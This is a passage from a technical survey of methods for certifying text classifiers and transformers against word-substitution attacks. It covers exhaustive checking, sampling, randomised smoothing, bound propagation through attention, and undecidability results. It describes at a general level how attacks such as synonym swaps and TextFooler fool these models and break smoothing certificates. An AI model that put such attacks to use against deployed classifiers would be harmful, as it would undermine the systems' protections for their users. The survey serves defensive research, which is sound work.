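| Keras, 5 numbers | 0.072 | 41.4% | 0.145 | 46.4% |
| Keras, 10 | 0.026 | 49.1% | 0.088 | 50.5% |
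| Keras, 25 | 0.022 | 58.5% | 0.032 | 59.7% |
| Keras, 50 | 0.015 | 69.2% | 0.024 | 75.1% |
| Keras, 100 | 0.011 | 77.9% | 0.015 | 80.7% |
| GloVe, 50 | 0.040 | 89.2% | 0.043 | 87.9% |
| GloVe, 100 | 0.027 | 90.1% | No result | 88.7% |

Here the ordinary radii are fairly close to the linear prediction. They fall by a factor of 6.5 for Keras, where √20 would give 4.5, and by 1.5 for GloVe, where √2 would give 1.4. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the networks differ in much more than dimension. The network with 5 numbers per word classified 41% of the news items correctly, and the one with 100 classified 78% correctly. Guessing among the four subjects would give about 25%. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, also found that the tightness of linear bounds can depend heavily on the trained network, so the same tool may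 give looser bounds for one of these classifiers than for another.

Counter-fitting doubled the radius for 5-dimensional embeddings and more than tripled it for 10-dimensional ones, but raised it by only about a third for 100-dimensional Keras embeddings and by 8% for 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings. It lowered the radius for 50-dimensional Twitter vectors from 0.050 to 0.033. Even after counter-fitting, the radius for Keras embeddings fell almost tenfold from 5 to 100 dimensions.

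### What the attacks add

If networks became more fragile as embeddings grew, attacks should become easier too. La Malfa and colleagues write that their attacks confirm the trend, but they compared attacks only between 50- and 100-dimensional embeddings, and only on the NEWS dataset.

| Embedding | Words with a harmful replacement found | Average distance to the nearest one | The same as a share of the diameter |
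|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 50 numbers | 34.0% | 0.405 | 0.057 |
| GloVe, 100 | 29.1% | 0.442 | 0.044 |
| Twitter vectors, 50 | 30.6% | 0.314 | 0.044 |
| Twitter vectors, 100 | 27.7% | 0.417 | 0.042 |

The search succeeded for slightly fewer words in the larger embeddings, and the harmful words it found were farther away. They were closer only when their distances were divided by the diameter. The results were mixed when two, three or four words could change.

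These attacks therefore give little support to the idea that larger embeddings make classifiers more fragile, but they do not refute it. The search covers only real words, so it would miss a decision boundary that had moved closer at points between words. Attack results were also not compared between embeddings of 10 and 50 numbers, where the verified radius on SST fell most.

### Separating the network from the verifier

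Attacks on images give clearer evidence about the networks, because researchers can change the number of coordinates without changing the content. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds coordinates but no information. They trained separate networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, accuracy on unchanged images was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute derivatives grew as √n, and attacks with a fixed limit per pixel succeeded more often. The experiment used no verifier, so in this case the networks themselves became more fragile.

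This fragility is avoidable, at least for copied pixels. At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel appears 64 times. A network that gave each copy 1/64 of the original weight would keep the same sum of absolute weights and therefore the same box radius. Strong training on attacked images removed the dependence on size, although accuracy on unchanged images began to fall at about the same point.

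Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each for one size. They then used attacks to find the smallest mean squared change per coordinate that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change was from about 6 to over 20 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64.

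In Euclidean distance, the same results show the opposite trend for the most robust networks. The squared distance is n times the mean squared change, and n is 39 times as large at 400 pixels as at 64. The distance for these networks therefore rose from 1.97 to 5.22 on photographs of food and from 0.93 to 1.22 on AI-generated images. It fell for some other networks, for example from 0.29 to 0.16 for an undefended ResNet-50 on the AI-generated images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the greater sensitivity per pixel comes from high-dimensional geometry or from the design of the networks.

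Chiu and colleagues isolated the effect of the verifier by testing different methods on the same image classifier, which had about 65,000 neurons, and the same perturbation sets, defined by Euclidean distance. Linear bounds with optimised slopes proved a correct label for 2.5% of the images, and adding branch and bound with cutting planes raised this only to 6%. A much cruder method, which multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a Euclidean distance, proved 47.5%. SDP-CROWN proved 63.5%, so at least 61% of the images were robust but the linear bounds could not prove it. These results show how large the loss can be for an input of 3,072 coordinates, but not how it grows with dimension.

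Xie and Alanwar offer a way to measure the verifier's share directly in text models. For a small box of radius ε, they compute

**looseness = (margin lost in the verifier's bound) / (ε × sum of the absolute derivatives of the margin).**

The denominator approximates how far the margin can actually fall. A value near 1 means the network's sensitivity limits the radius, while a value of 10 means the bound falls ten times as fast as the margin. In one of their gated recurrent networks, zonotopes could certify words farther back in the text than boxes could, and zonotopes with more noise symbols could certify words even farther back. Computing the looseness of La Malfa and colleagues' classifiers at each embedding size would show how much of the drop in radius on AG News comes from the verifier. For the Euclidean radii on SST, the length of the derivative vector would replace the sum.

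## What can counting and sampling say where proof fails?

The verifiers in the previous sections lose precision because they replace words with regions of embedding space. Running the classifier on the texts themselves avoids this loss, and the size of the embedding no longer matters, but the number of texts becomes the difficulty.

### Running every text

Suppose a text has n words, each with at most v options, including the original word. To make up to r replacements, one picks r positions and fills each with one of its options. This gives at most

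**C(n, r) × vʳ ≤ (nv)ʳ**

texts, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the n positions. For any fixed r, the limit is a polynomial in the length of the text. Yang and colleagues conclude that one can prove or refute robustness against r replacements in polynomial time, provided that a single run of the classifier takes polynomial time. The hardness results for word lists still stand, because they let the number of replacements grow with the text.

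Polynomial growth can still be fast. The table shows the number of texts when 100 words are replaceable and each has five substitutes.

| Replacements allowed | Texts | Time at 1,000 texts per second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 501 | 0.5 seconds |
| Up to 2 | 124,251 | 2 minutes |
| Up to 3 | 20,336,751 | 5.6 hours |
| Up to 4 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 29 days |

Yang and colleagues' checks of BERT on the long IMDB reviews, which found 87.3% of the texts robust for one replacement and 61.5% for up to three, show the same pattern in their running times:

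| Replacements allowed | Average time for a robust text | Average time for a text with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 3.1 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Up to 2 | 247 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Up to 3 | 6,448 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

A proof must cover every text on the list, but a search for a harmful text can stop once it finds one. On SNLI, whose sentences average eight words, BERT was robust on only 28.6% of examples with one replacement and 6.4% with up to four.

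The finished list is a proof that anyone can check by rerunning the classifier. Yang and colleagues point out that with other methods, it is hard to tell whether a "verified" result reflects a true property or a programming error.

*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) combines exhaustive checking with an attack. It tries all one-word changes, then all two-word changes, and so on. After each round without a counterexample, it runs an attack that may change more words. A user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid lower and upper bounds. For one Yelp review, the bounds were 1 and 9 after the first round and met at 3 after the third.

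In a test with BERT, the bounds met within two rounds for over 850 of almost 900 correctly classified texts. The bounds meet when the program finds a harmful change, so one or two replacements were enough to fool the classifier on most of these texts. This result is much worse than Yang and colleagues' for IMDB, but the two teams used different lists of substitutes. Sun and Ruan also had to limit text length and the number of synonyms.

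### Estimating the share of harmless changes

More replacements make checking every text impractical, but one can still estimate how many keep the correct label. Yang and colleagues draw N texts uniformly at random from the perturbation set and count how many the model labels correctly.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a count is likely to be from the truth. If p is the true share and p̂ the share in the sample, then for any error ε,

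**probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²).**

To keep this probability below a chosen value δ, one sets 2e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ and solves for N:

**N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).**

For an error of 0.025 and a failure probability of 0.005, this is 5.9915/0.00125, or 4,794 samples after rounding up. Yang and colleagues used 5,000. The size of the perturbation set does not appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for a thousand texts or for 10⁸⁰. Halving the error quadruples the sample, but dividing the failure probability by a hundred raises the sample only to 8,478.

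The team applied this to 1,000 IMDB reviews and allowed up to a quarter of the words to be replaced. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT gave the correct label to more than nine tenths of the sampled versions. BERT probably mislabeled many of the remaining reviews even without replacements, since its accuracy on unchanged reviews was 92.27%.

### Rare changes that are easy to find

The same team also attacked BERT on 1,000 reviews that it had classified correctly, again changing at most a quarter of the words. The attack replaces one word at a time, keeping only the most promising versions at each step and looking ahead to choose the next position. It succeeded on 89.9% of the reviews and replaced 4.52 words on average. Reviews in the collection average 215 words.

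These two results are compatible. Suppose only one replacement changes the label, and it does so whatever happens to the other words. If a random version changes a quarter of the words and picks each replacement from five substitutes, it has a ¼ × ⅕ = 5% chance of containing that replacement. About 95% of the versions then keep the label, so the review passes the nine-tenths test even though an attacker can change the label by replacing one word.

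Random sampling can also miss every harmful version of a message. For example, a message might have 20 replaceable words with five substitutes each, and a label that changes only when six particular words are each replaced by a particular substitute. If the original word and its five substitutes are equally likely at each position, a random version is harmful with a probability of (1/6)⁶, or 1 in 46,656. A sample of 5,000 would contain no harmful version about 90% of the time, although 6¹⁴, or 78 billion, exist. An attack that tries all 100 single replacements, keeps the one that reduces the margin most and repeats this would find a harmful version in at most 600 runs, provided that each of the six necessary replacements reduces the margin more than any of the other 94.

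Even 5,000 correct answers in a row show only that the harmful share is below about 0.11%, at a failure probability of 0.005. This message has 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions, so almost four trillion of them could still be counterexamples.

Yang and colleagues conclude that well-trained classifiers are usually robust when nobody is trying to fool them. This assumes that people choose each synonym with roughly equal probability. Real writers prefer some words over others, and if a preferred word misleads the classifier, it would appear more often in their writing than in the sample.

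### Turning votes into a certificate

A network that labels most neighbours of a text correctly may still mislabel a particular one. Randomised smoothing solves this problem by building a smoothed classifier from an existing network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier's label is the base classifier's majority vote over randomly changed versions of the input. Similar texts produce similar changed versions and therefore similar votes, so a large majority at one text guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives nearby texts the same label.

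Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, adapted this method, which researchers had mainly used for images, to word substitutions. It works as follows:

1. Give each word a pool of up to 100 related words, found by following chains of synonyms and keeping the closest.
2. Replace every word with a random member of its pool and run the base classifier on the result. Do this 5,000 times.
3. Count the votes for each class. The class with the most votes is the label.
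4. Calculate how many votes the permitted replacements could change, and issue a certificate if the winner's lead is large enough.

The calculation in step 4 depends on how much the pools overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "great", and their two pools share 90 of 100 words. One can then pair the random draws for the two texts so that they agree 90% of the time. When they agree, the base classifier receives the same text and gives the same vote. The replacement can therefore change the vote share of any class by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker replaces two such words, the draws agree 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the limit is 19 points. In general, the limit is

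**q = 1 − (overlap for word 1 × overlap for word 2 × …),**

where each overlap is the smallest one between the word's pool and the pool of any permitted synonym. If only some of the words may change, the formula uses those with the smallest overlaps.

In the worst case, the winner loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the lead must exceed 2q. The certificate also needs an allowance for sampling error, because 5,000 votes only approximate the true shares. Ye and colleagues derive this allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. With two classes and an error probability of 1%, it reduces the lead by 0.046.

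Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 votes are for "positive" and 1,000 for "negative". The lead is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If every overlap is 90%, the certificate depends on the number of words that may change:

| Words that may change | Largest shift q | 0.6 − 2q − 0.046 | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.354 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.174 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.344 | −0.134 | No |

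The smoothed classifier keeps the label "positive" under any three permitted replacements. Showing this does not require running the classifier on the changed texts or knowing anything about the network inside it.

### Why smoothing is also incomplete

A vote of 3,500 to 1,500 gives a lead of 0.4. For two replacements, the calculation is 0.4 − 0.38 − 0.046 = −0.026, so there is no certificate. A larger sample would help in this case, because 50,000 votes in the same proportions would reduce the allowance from 0.046 to 0.015 and raise the result to 0.005, just above zero.

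Sampling more votes does not make q less conservative. The formula assumes that the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up whenever the two draws differ. Ye and colleagues prove that some base classifier with the same vote shares behaves this way, so no certificate based on these shares alone can be tighter. But the actual classifier may lose very few votes, so a smoothed classifier can be robust without a certificate, just as an ordinary network can be robust without a proof from linear bounds.

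The size of the pools also involves a trade-off. Larger pools overlap more but change the text more. Ye and colleagues measured the effect for a convolutional network on IMDB, with every word allowed to change at once:

| Words per pool | Accuracy on unchanged reviews | Correct label certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
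| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

In the same experiment, the interval training method of Jia and colleagues reached 79.7%. Smoothing had a larger advantage on five-class Amazon reviews, where it certified 24.9% compared with 14.0%. Smoothing also works with BERT, for which those interval methods were unsuitable, and certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews.

That figure is almost the same as the 87.34% that Yang and colleagues found by exhaustive checking, but they checked an ordinary BERT classifier against one replacement. Ye and colleagues certified a vote over thousands of BERT's answers, against replacements at every position. The certificate does not make an ordinary BERT classifier more robust. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, such a classifier had 91% accuracy on unchanged reviews and only 20.1% under attack.

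### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER needs a list of permitted synonyms. Another form of smoothing masks most of the words and takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions from the rest. If the mask covers every word in which two texts differ, the base classifier receives the same input for both. The certificate therefore holds for any replacement words.

For a text of n words of which s stay visible, at least one of d changed words is visible with probability

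**Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).**

This takes the place of q, so the lead must be larger than 2Δ. The lead can't exceed 1, which limits the radius even for a perfect base classifier. If 2 of 20 words stay visible, Δ is 0.447 for five changed words and 0.521 for six, so even a unanimous vote can certify at most five. If 10 of 20 stay visible, Δ is 0.5 for a single changed word, so even a unanimous vote can't certify one change. This is why such methods often hide about 90% of the text.

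*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words instead of masking them. Deletion can remove an inserted word as well as a replaced one, so the method's certificates also cover insertions and deletions. The deletion rate rises with text length because long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The table gives the average number of edits the method certified, counting misclassified texts as zero.

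| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Average certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| LUN news articles | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

A variant that tunes the deletion rate separately for each range of lengths raised the average to 12.35 edits on the emails and 10.69 on the news articles, with accuracies of 96.9% and 95.1%. On IMDB, raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% increased the average from 0.34 to 4.26 edits but lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 85.3%.

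Certifying an IMDB review took 2.9 seconds on average, using 5,000 votes on the shortened texts. The median certified region contained at least about 6 × 10¹⁴ texts, too many to check one by one.

A certificate that covers about three edits guarantees nothing against an attack that makes ten. On 200 IMDB reviews, the attack TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones, reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%. The smoothing still helped, since a classifier trained on attacked inputs without smoothing fell from 94.0% to 10.0%.

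### Certificates for language models

Smoothing needs only the base classifier's answers, so researchers can apply it to models they can reach only through a company's online interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with ChatGPT-3.5. It first uses a language model to keep only the most informative words, then creates 1,000 versions of the shortened text by replacing random words with synonyms. It clusters these versions by meaning, keeps only the largest cluster, and chooses the label by majority vote within it.

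The table compares the average number of replacements that three methods certified, starting from the same shortened texts. RanMASK uses masking alone, and SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in the masked words. GSM8K is a collection of math word problems whose "label" is the final number.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
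| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's numbers are better understood as estimates than as guarantees. Its formula multiplies Δ by a factor for how often the answer changes when a changed word is visible. Nobody can measure that factor for every possible replacement, so CluCERT uses the winner's vote share instead, which relies on an unproven assumption of independence. With a vote share of 0.7, the assumed shift is 30% smaller than the worst case.

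The proof also requires two texts to become identical once the mask covers their differences. They may still differ if synonyms of the hidden words fill the gaps, because different words have different synonyms. The radius applies to the shortened text, so it does not cover a replacement in the full text that changes which words the language model keeps.

### When an attack breaks a certificate

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, report that attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates from existing smoothing methods on SST-2. The classifiers were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks. The team argues that changing a word can change the route, so the certificate no longer describes the same function. Their own method also certifies that the routes stay within a fixed group of subnetworks. It takes about twice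 as long, but in their example attacks broke none of its certificates.

But the routing explanation is incomplete. The proof behind masking allows any base classifier, including a network that chooses its route from the input, because such a network is still a single function from texts to labels. If the votes and the certificate follow the theorem, attacks on the smoothed classifier should break very few certificates. A rate of 30% would be easier to explain if the attacks targeted the model's single answer instead of the vote, or if the certified procedure departed from the theorem.

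Because the method relies on sampling, it allows some errors. With an error probability of 1%, as in SAFER, up to 10 of every 1,000 texts that do not qualify for a certificate can be expected to receive one anyway. CluCERT and AdaptDel allow 5%. Errors can also occur when the system classifies a text, because the guarantee applies to the exact vote shares, which a running system has to estimate from a limited number of votes. If the vote on a changed text is close, the system may choose the wrong class even though the certificate is valid.

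Thousands of runs per text also take a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates as an alternative that takes less compute than smoothing with about 2,000 runs per input. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the average rate of wrong approvals over many inputs, so the rate can be higher for some kinds of text than for others.

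## How far has verification got with transformers and large language models?

A verifier that gives proofs with no probability of error has to bound every operation inside the network, which smoothing does not need to do. In a transformer, the hardest operations to bound are in the attention layers, where each word's representation takes in information from the other words.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

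For each word, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. Word i's score for word j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns word i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output for word i is the weighted sum of all the values.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, which linear bounds handle exactly. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product can depend on the replaced word. The verifier then has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers, whose graph is a saddle-shaped surface.

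Shi and colleagues, who published the first verifier for transformers in 2020, enclose this surface between two planes. Suppose a query entry q lies between q⁻ and q⁺, and a key entry k lies between k⁻ and k⁺. Then (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) and (q − q⁻)(k − k⁻) are never negative, and multiplying them out gives

**qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺**

**qk ≥ k⁻q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁻.**

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the upper plane is q − k + 1 and the lower plane is −q − k − 1. At the centre, where q = k = 0, the upper plane is at 1, but the product is 0. At the corner where q = 1 and k = −1, the upper plane is at 3, but the product is −1. Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane has a smaller average error over the square.

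The error at the centre is always half the width of q's range times half the width of k's. It is 0.01 when both ranges are ±0.1, and it grows a hundredfold when both become ten times as wide.

A dot product adds up many such errors. In Shi and colleagues' main networks, each query has 64 entries. If every entry ranges from −1 to 1, the upper planes allow a dot product of 64 at the centre, where the true value is 0. Dividing by √64 gives a score of 8. If there is one other word, with a score of exactly 0, the true weights are ½ each, but the bound allows the first word a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997. With ranges of ±0.1, the score could reach only 0.08 and the weight 0.52.

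The errors grow with depth. In the first layer, replacing one word changes only that word's query, key and value, so most products still have one known factor. But the replaced word affects the first layer's output at every position. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that every position is therefore uncertain from the second layer on. Each later layer multiplies ranges that the previous layers' errors have widened.

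Interval bound propagation loses precision quickly as layers are added. On Yelp reviews with one changed word, the average radius it verified was 0.0003 for one layer, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for two and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three. Linear bounds lose precision much more slowly. On SST, the Euclidean radius that Shi and colleagues verified was 69% of the attack distance for one layer, 50% for two and 29% for three.

### Softmax and normalisation

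Softmax gives a word with score s₁ the weight e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …). If there are two words with scores between −1 and 1, the first word's weight is at most 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator with separate intervals ignores that e^s₁ appears in both, and gives an upper bound of 2.72/0.74 = 3.69, even though no weight can exceed 1.

Shi and colleagues also split softmax into steps and use linear bounds for the exponentials, the reciprocal of their sum and the final product. Their lower line for an exponential must stay above zero, or the sum in the denominator could reach zero and its reciprocal would have no finite bound. For a score s between −2 and 2, this rules out the tangent at the midpoint, 1 + s, which is negative at s = −2. The permitted line is just above zero at s = −2 and reaches only 1.46 at s = 2, where the exponential is 7.39.

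Later methods bound softmax as a single function. Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *GaLileo* (2024), use the fact that a word's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Two evaluations therefore give the exact range of the weight, here 0.12 to 0.88. They also compute the slope of the bounding plane separately for each score, which takes at most 2n cases for a sentence of n words, while extending the older rules directly could require up to 3ⁿ. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives curved bounds and uses planes tangent to them, which improved on the earlier linear bounds for small image networks and a transformer trained on SST.

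Layer normalisation is a smaller part of the transformer but causes some of the largest losses of precision in the bounds. It subtracts the mean from the numbers at each position and divides by their standard deviation. If a number may lie on either side of the mean, the linear lower bound on its squared deviation is 0. When this happens to many numbers, the lower bound on the standard deviation gets close to zero and the bound on the quotient can become huge.

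Shi and colleagues therefore trained the networks without the division. For one-layer networks on Yelp, accuracy hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%, but the verified radius rose from 0.13% of the attack distance to 48%. This percentage is a fairer measure than the radius itself because the attack distances of the two networks differ by a factor of 15. Zhang and colleagues also left out the division, as did Liu and colleagues in their standard networks. Most of the published radii are therefore for transformers that the researchers changed to make them easier to verify.

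### Deeper networks

Substituting backwards through attention takes a lot of computation because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues push linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and substitute backwards through the rest. On a small Yelp network, this took 26 seconds and verified a radius of 0.946. Full backward substitution took 140 seconds for almost the same radius, 0.947. Pushing bounds forwards through the whole network took 12 seconds but verified a radius of only 0.599.

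*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes. DeepT adds noise symbols with a limit on their combined size, so it can describe a Euclidean ball exactly. The paper reported average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. DeepT also certified long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every version of these texts would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

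Later papers disagree about how DeepT compares with Shi and colleagues' method. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is faster but does not verify more, while Zhang and colleagues call it slower and more precise. The figures in *GaLileo* support the second description. The table gives average Euclidean radii for Yelp networks with 128 numbers per word.

| Layers | Shi and colleagues | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo's softmax bounds with zonotopes |
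|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 12 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.025 | 0.068 |

DeepT certifies a radius about 16 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method does for six-layer networks, but only 1.4 times as large for three-layer ones. At six layers, DeepT took about 48 seconds per word, compared with 27 for Shi and colleagues' method. Huang and colleagues tested networks of at most three layers, where the two methods' radii are still close.

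GaLileo takes about as long to run as Shi and colleagues' method. Its abstract gives a gain in radius of up to 3.24 times, although the largest in its main results is 2.91. These gains are small compared with the effect of depth. On SST, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes, GaLileo's radius fell from 1.749 with three layers to 0.620 with six and 0.023 with twelve. Changing more words also reduces the radius. For a three-layer SST network, the average Euclidean radius was 0.337 for a single word, 0.149 when the two words with the smallest radii changed together, and 0.047 when the five with the smallest did.

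### Blending two planes

Each product has a second pair of bounding planes, which touch the saddle along its other edges. For q and k between −1 and 1, they are −q + k + 1 above and q + k − 1 below. The smaller of the two upper planes, 1 − |q − k|, is a tighter bound than either alone, but it is not a plane. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially with the number of products.

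Liu and colleagues published a way around this in 2026 under the name BuFFeT. They write the smaller of the upper planes U₁ and U₂ as

**U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)**

and replace the ReLU with a line of slope α between 0 and 1, as verifiers do for ordinary neurons. The result is a single plane, (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. With α = 0 it is the plane used by Shi and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues arrived at the same blend and noticed that every α gives the same average error. In the example, every blended upper plane still allows 1 at the centre. Blending helps because it can tilt a plane to suit the rest of the network.

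Suppose q and k both equal an input t between −1 and 1, and the margin is 2 + qk + 2t. This equals (t + 1)² + 1, so its minimum is 1. The blended lower planes give a bound of 1 + 4αt, whose minimum is 1 − 4α. This minimum is exact at α = 0, but falls to −1 at α = ½ and −3 at α = 1. If the last term of the margin is −2t instead, α = 1 gives the exact minimum and α = 0 gives −3.

BuFFeT's fast variant picks 0 or 1 for each product with DeepPoly's area rule, and its slow variant adjusts all the slopes step by step to raise the bound on the margin. Liu and colleagues tested both on 1,400 tasks with a single changed word, using ten networks with up to six layers, including two versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer model based on BERT. The verified radii were close to those of Shi and colleagues' method on one-layer networks, but on six-layer networks they were up to 1.8 times as large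 with the fast variant and up to 3.6 times as large with the slow one. On TinyBERT, they were up to about 2.7 times as large.

| Network, trained on SST | Shi and colleagues | Fast variant | Slow variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.72 s |
| 6 layers | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |

On one task, the older method gave a negative bound on the margin, and the slow variant raised it above zero after about 800 steps. The fast variant did worse than the older method on a few tasks, and the slow variant did worse than it on one, because neither variant is guaranteed to find the best slopes.

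Liu and colleagues did not compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so the gain of 3.6 times does not show that BuFFeT is the most precise verifier for transformers. In the *GaLileo* experiments, which used different networks, DeepT's radius at six layers was 11 times that of Shi and colleagues' method for the distance measure used in the BuFFeT tests.

### How large are the verified networks?

In Casadio and colleagues' survey, the text networks studied in deterministic verification have roughly 10⁴ to 10⁶ parameters, and those in work on smoothing have 10⁸ to 10⁹. The newer transformers raise the deterministic figure to about 10⁷. A layer that uses w numbers per word and h feed-forward neurons has about 4w² + 2wh weights. The estimates below use this formula and leave out the word-embedding table, which a verifier does not have to bound.

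| Largest text networks tested | Layers | Numbers per word | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 | 256 | 1.6 million |
| BuFFeT, TinyBERT | 4 | 312 | 4.6 million |
| BuFFeT, standard network | 6 | 512 | 9.4 million |
| GaLileo | 12 | 512 | 14 million |

A verifier can run on a network and still prove little about it. For the 12-layer network in the last row, which was trained on SST, GaLileo verified an average Euclidean radius of only 0.011.

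BERT, with 110 million parameters, is still beyond these methods. In 2020, Shi and colleagues considered it too hard to verify tightly, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues again left out larger pre-trained models because current techniques and their own hardware were too limited. Exact methods are further behind; Liu and colleagues mention one for transformers that replace softmax with a simpler function, sparsemax, but it scales less well than linear bounds.

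GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and developers have since released models with about a trillion. That is some 70,000 times as many as in GaLileo's largest network. Longer texts also require more attention scores. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. For a 32-word review, the longest in most of these tests, each head computes 1,024 scores. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each head computes about five billion, even though each token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

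### Questions about every possible input

All of these proofs concern changes to one given text. A developer might also want to know that a transformer never accepts a certain kind of message, whatever its length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the basic form of this question, whether any text makes a given transformer output 1. One of its examples is a transformer that should accept a text only if a permitted value follows each key. Proving this means showing that the transformer never outputs 1 for a text that breaks this rule.

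The question is undecidable for an idealised type of transformer, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network, however long it runs. These transformers use "hardmax" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions, and the proof encodes an undecidable tiling puzzle. Limiting the length of the text or the precision of the numbers makes the question decidable but still very hard.

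| Type of transformer | Length of text | Is there an input with the given output? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, with information about word positions | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits per value | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Attention to exactly one position at a time | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hardmax, with information about word positions | At most n words | NP-complete |

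NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a certificate may take exponential time. The last row applies when the problem's size grows with n itself. If it grows only with the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves the result on attention to a single position. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, whereas NP-hardness does so only if P ≠ NP. The proof uses the fact that a fairly small transformer can check a count up to 2^(2^N), which for N = 6 is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The shortest text that such a network accepts can therefore be extremely long, and tests on shorter texts would never find it.

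Other idealised models give similar results. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) reports undecidability for networks that average over the highest-scoring positions, even without information about word order. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a proof of undecidability for two-layer networks with ordinary softmax and leaves the one-layer case open. It also shows that, with a limit on length, proving that a certain output never occurs is coNP-complete even for networks with only two attention layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward parts.

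The undecidability theorem of Sälzer and colleagues rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and automatic for every transformer of the kind they study and for texts of any length. The proofs described above are still possible, because a list of word replacements for one text contains only texts of limited length and because, as Sälzer and colleagues note, the theorem does not rule out incomplete methods.

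### What generation adds

A classifier gives one label, while a language model produces a sequence. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

If the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, a verifier can in principle prove that every prompt in the perturbation set produces the same answer, word for word. At each step, it takes the original answer's earlier tokens as given and proves that the next one scores higher than every other token for all of these prompts. A 100-token answer requires 100 such proofs, each covering perhaps 50,000 candidate tokens, and if one fails, the answer isn't certified. Even if each proof succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 37% of 100-token answers would be certified.

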